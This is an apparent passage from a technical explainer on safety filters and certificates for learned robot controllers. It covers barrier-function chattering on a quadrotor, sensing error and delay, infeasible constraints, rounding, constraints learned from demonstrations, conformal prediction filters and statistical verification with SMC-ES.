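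They tested this on a 33-gram quadrotor that could move only up and down. Its safe set was an ellipse in height and vertical speed, covering heights from about 0.25 to 2 metres. With that shape, the thrust's coefficient is zero whenever the quadrotor isn't moving vertically. The policy reduced thrust by 5% of the quadrotor's weight to make it sink. The standard filter, which updated every 0.167 seconds, switched rapidly between thrust changes of −14% and +37% of the weight, and the quadrotor left the safe set.

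Brunke and colleagues tried three repairs on the same machine:

- A penalty pulled the action towards hovering in the problem states. The quadrotor stayed inside the safe set, and the rapid switching shrank to about 2% of its weight.
- Rotating the ellipse moved the problem states out of the way. There were no violations, but a rotated set may no longer be a valid safe set, so the designer has to check it again.
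- Five straight-line limits replaced the ellipse. The quadrotor briefly broke the new limits but not the original ones, and the smaller set gave up a large part of the original.

The penalty is probably the most practical option for larger systems, where finding all the problem states can take too much computation. It needs a backup controller that can bring the system out of those states.

### Sensing error and delay

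A barrier filter uses the state that the sensors report. In a hardware test from *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a controller that ignored sensing error drove a robot off its platform, and the robot tipped over after 24 seconds. A filter with a tunable margin performed about as well as the paper's own method in simulation, but broke the safety limit when the sensing error varied over time. The paper's method increases the margin only near the edge of the safe set.

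In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) work out which extra terms in the barrier condition make it robust to errors in the estimated state. The engineer doesn't need to know the size of the error beforehand, but the size still matters, because no controller can stop for a wall that its sensor places 100 metres too far away.

Delay has a similar effect to sensing error, because the state has changed by the time the action arrives. Brunke and colleagues name two sources of delay, solving the filter's optimisation problem and sending signals. A controller can predict the system's state when the action takes effect and apply the barrier condition to that predicted state, but the prediction needs an accurate model.

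These allowances add up. Suppose the car's speedometer reads 10 m/s and can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, its distance sensor can be wrong by 0.5 metres, and the car coasts for 0.2 seconds before its brakes respond.

| Allowance | Smallest safe distance reading |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 m |
| Sensor errors | 11.5 m |
| Sensor errors and delay | 13.6 m |
| Sensor errors, delay and a wet road | 16.4 m |

On most days the brakes are good and the sensors are nearly right, and the car wastes about six metres.

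### No feasible action

Constraint layers can guarantee a feasible output only if one exists. If demand rises to 200 MW when three generators can supply at most 150 MW in total, CAffNet discards every candidate and has nothing to return. Πnet returns outputs that add up to 200 MW, so at least one generator is over its limit. The grid then needs another response, such as disconnecting 50 MW of demand, and an engineer has to decide beforehand which constraint to relax.

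Safety margins make this problem more likely. At the edge of the car's safe set, full braking only keeps d − v²/10 constant, so any extra term in the barrier condition requires more braking than the car can deliver. Breeden and colleagues prove that their best correction always leaves a permitted action if the original condition can be met everywhere with room to spare and the time step is short enough. The car has no room to spare with d − v²/10, but it has some with the more cautious margin d − v²/8, which full braking on a dry road at 10 m/s increases by 2.5 metres per second.

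Predictive filters can also run out of feasible plans after an unexpected disturbance. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that this can happen even with robust versions, because they assume the disturbance's size or probability distribution is known. Their recovery method adds a second optimisation at each step, but the necessary slack depends only on the current state, so the computer can solve this optimisation while the policy is still choosing its action.

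A fallback also has to suit the machine. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a quadrotor that cuts its motors falls.

### Tolerance and rounding

For a barrier filter, the effect of a solver's tolerance is easy to bound. If every action misses the barrier condition by at most ε, so that ḣ ≥ −αh − ε, then a system that starts safe always has

h ≥ −ε/α.

With h in metres, ε = 0.001 m/s and α = 1 per second, the robot can end up at most a millimetre outside its safe set. With a smaller α, the same solver error can take it further outside. The engineer can prevent this by tightening the condition by ε, provided the robot has enough control authority to meet the stricter condition.

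One-step formulas are exact in theory, but a computer rounds each result. Single-precision numbers, which neural networks commonly use, have a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which the layer can amplify. In the earlier example with limits on y₁ and y₁ + 0.01y₂, the matrix that HardNet-Aff inverts has a condition number of about 40,000, so the relative error in the correction could reach roughly 0.2%. Double precision would make this error negligible. Because of rounding, an engineer should check the final numbers against the constraints even when the method has an exact formula.

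Equalities can't be tightened, so there the physical system has to tolerate a small mismatch.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

A larger margin doesn't make up for a missing constraint. A car with a perfect barrier function for walls can still hit a cyclist. Zhao and colleagues write that CAffNet's guarantees cover only the constraints it receives, and do not ensure that the list is complete, that the model is accurate or that conditions in use match those in training. They warn that relying too much on the method could itself lead to unsafe behaviour, and recommend independent validation, monitoring and a safety analysis specific to the application.

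Some constraints are hard to write down but visible in how experts behave. If skilled drivers always take the long way around an empty-looking field, something is probably wrong with the field. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turned this idea into a method that learns from safe demonstrations alone. It assumes that the expert's reward is known and works as follows:

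1. A network learns how actions change the state, using the demonstrations.
2. The method takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random changes to the actions and simulates the result with that network.
3. If the altered actions would earn more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of later reward, the method treats the simulated path as unsafe.
4. A second network learns a constraint that permits the demonstrations and forbids those paths.

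The training loss also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. If the expert could gain reward by moving in some direction but doesn't, these conditions imply that a constraint prevents that move.

The third step rests on a short proof. If the altered actions earned more reward and broke no constraint, the expert could have taken them, continued as well as possible from there, and beaten the demonstration. That is impossible if the demonstration was the best allowed, so at least one point on the altered path must be unsafe. The proof assumes a perfect expert, an exact model and exact estimates of later reward, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect any of these to hold exactly. It also doesn't identify which point is unsafe, but the training loss pushes up the average constraint value along the whole path.

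In tests on four simulated mazes, the overlap between the method's learned unsafe regions and the true ones, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.707. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs data from possibly unsafe behaviour, reached 0.425. For every method, the 15% of positions with the highest scores were marked as unsafe, so the comparison tested the shape and location of the regions more than their size.

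A planner that used the learned maps still broke the true constraints in 4% to 9% of time steps, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of these violations came from the tracking controller, which cut corners when following the planned path. Even with the true map, the planner broke constraints in up to 6% of steps. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE, but none of its averages was zero.

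When the form of the constraint was known and only one number was missing, a related method did very well on three of four systems. On the fourth, a four-legged robot, it placed a boundary at −2.05 instead of −3, an error that happened to be on the safe side.

Demonstrations also don't show a limit that the expert never came near. A constraint layer will enforce an inferred constraint exactly even if the constraint is wrong, so for now, inferred constraints are best used as suggestions for an engineer to review.

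### What 99% means in a conformal filter

When a robot moves among people, nobody can model exactly what they will do. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into an error bound. The method works with any predictor and any probability distribution.

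Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in half a second, and engineers measure its error on 1,000 recorded runs not used for training. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to fall in any place when all 1,001 errors are ranked. There is therefore at least a 99% chance that it is no larger than the 991st smallest recorded error. The filter uses that recorded error as the radius of a circle around the predicted position and keeps the robot outside it.

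The prediction must hold at every step of a run, so Strawn and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. Their runs last about 80 steps, so a 1% chance of failure per run leaves 0.0125% per step. They used 1,000 recorded runs, and at that failure rate their error bound is the 1,001st smallest of 1,000 errors, which their formula defines as infinite. A finite bound would require at least 7,999 runs, so the finite bounds in their experiments cannot provide the 99% guarantee for a whole run.

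The filter still reduced collisions from 49 to 10 and timeouts from 14 to 8 in 1,000 simulated runs with four other agents, while the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. A version that assumed normally distributed errors averaged 10 seconds. The theorem assumes that the filter always stays outside the circles, but the filter doesn't always do so, because it is itself a network trained with penalties.

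Even a correct 99% guarantee is an average over all the situations in the data, so the failures can all happen in the same kind of situation. A limit on the average number of crashes has the same weakness.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot doesn't change how others move, although people step aside for robots. Strawn and colleagues checked this assumption indirectly by comparing prediction errors between runs where the agents came close to each other and runs where they kept apart. The errors looked almost the same except in the group with the largest distances, which had few runs.

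A small change in the environment weakens the guarantee gradually. If the change makes no event more than 5 percentage points more likely, a 1% failure rate can rise to at most 6%. A large change removes the guarantee entirely, so a filter calibrated on commuters has none outside a primary school at break time. Engineers can widen the bounds whenever recent predictions were poor, but only after the errors have started.

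### Statistical verification of whole policies

Conformal prediction bounds the error of one component. Statistical model checking tests the whole controller on random simulated runs and bounds the probability that it fails. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, July 2026) builds these tests into training. Its program improves a network by trying random changes to its parameters on a set of scenarios. It then tests the result on new random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set, and repeats until a policy passes a long series of tests without a failure.

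The test shows with 99% confidence that the policy has at most a 1% chance of breaking a safety constraint or earning less than a stated reward in a randomly drawn scenario. The confidence is below 100% because a worse policy could pass the test by luck.

Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a flawed policy will pass by chance. Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 consecutive successes for each verified policy, which is enough to keep this risk low. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so even with 100 such candidates, the chance that any would pass is less than 0.5%.

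The results are strong for simulated robots. The verified minimum reward on a humanoid was 12,240, higher than the average rewards reported for ten competing methods. The policies passed verification with no violations on six tasks with a speed limit, while CPO exceeded the limit on all six. Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 published policies for four walking robots, and only six passed the safety test. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 11,000 processor hours, compared with 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card for ordinary reinforcement learning.

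According to the paper's introduction, the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state. But the certificate allows a fall in up to 1% of scenarios, which would be up to ten failures a day for a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day. Showing with the same confidence that failures occur in at most one trip in a million would take about 4.6 million simulated trips without a failure.

Those percentages apply only to scenarios that the simulator generates. If every simulated road is dry, a car can pass millions of tests and then crash on every wet road. Curcio and colleagues also trained and verified a second set of policies with 1% random noise in the sensors and motors. With this noise, the verified reward of one two-legged walker fell from 6,482 to 4,722. The walker's new certificate covers that noise, but not a broken sensor or a slippery floor.

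### From laboratory tests to certification

On hardware, several of the assumptions behind a guarantee can fail at once, and it can be hard to tell which one caused a violation. When the quadrotor broke its new straight-line limits, Brunke and colleagues could not determine whether the model or the long time step was the cause. Many of the newer methods haven't yet been tested on hardware. Zhao and colleagues leave tests of CAffNet on physical robots to future work, as Curcio and colleagues do for SMC-ES.

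The "certificates" in this research are mathematical or statistical statements about a model, whereas a regulator certifies a particular product, considering its sensors, its software and the hazards it will meet. This difference is one reason Mestres and colleagues replaced most solver calls with explicit formulas. SMC-ES can export its networks for small onboard computers, but the exported program differs from the one that passed the tests, so an engineer would have to verify it as well.

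Brunke, Zhao, Curcio and their colleagues report no certified deployment of their methods. The quadrotor and the robot that fell off its platform were tested in laboratories. These tests are useful mainly because they exposed failures that the theorems had ruled out by assuming ideal sensors and continuous control.
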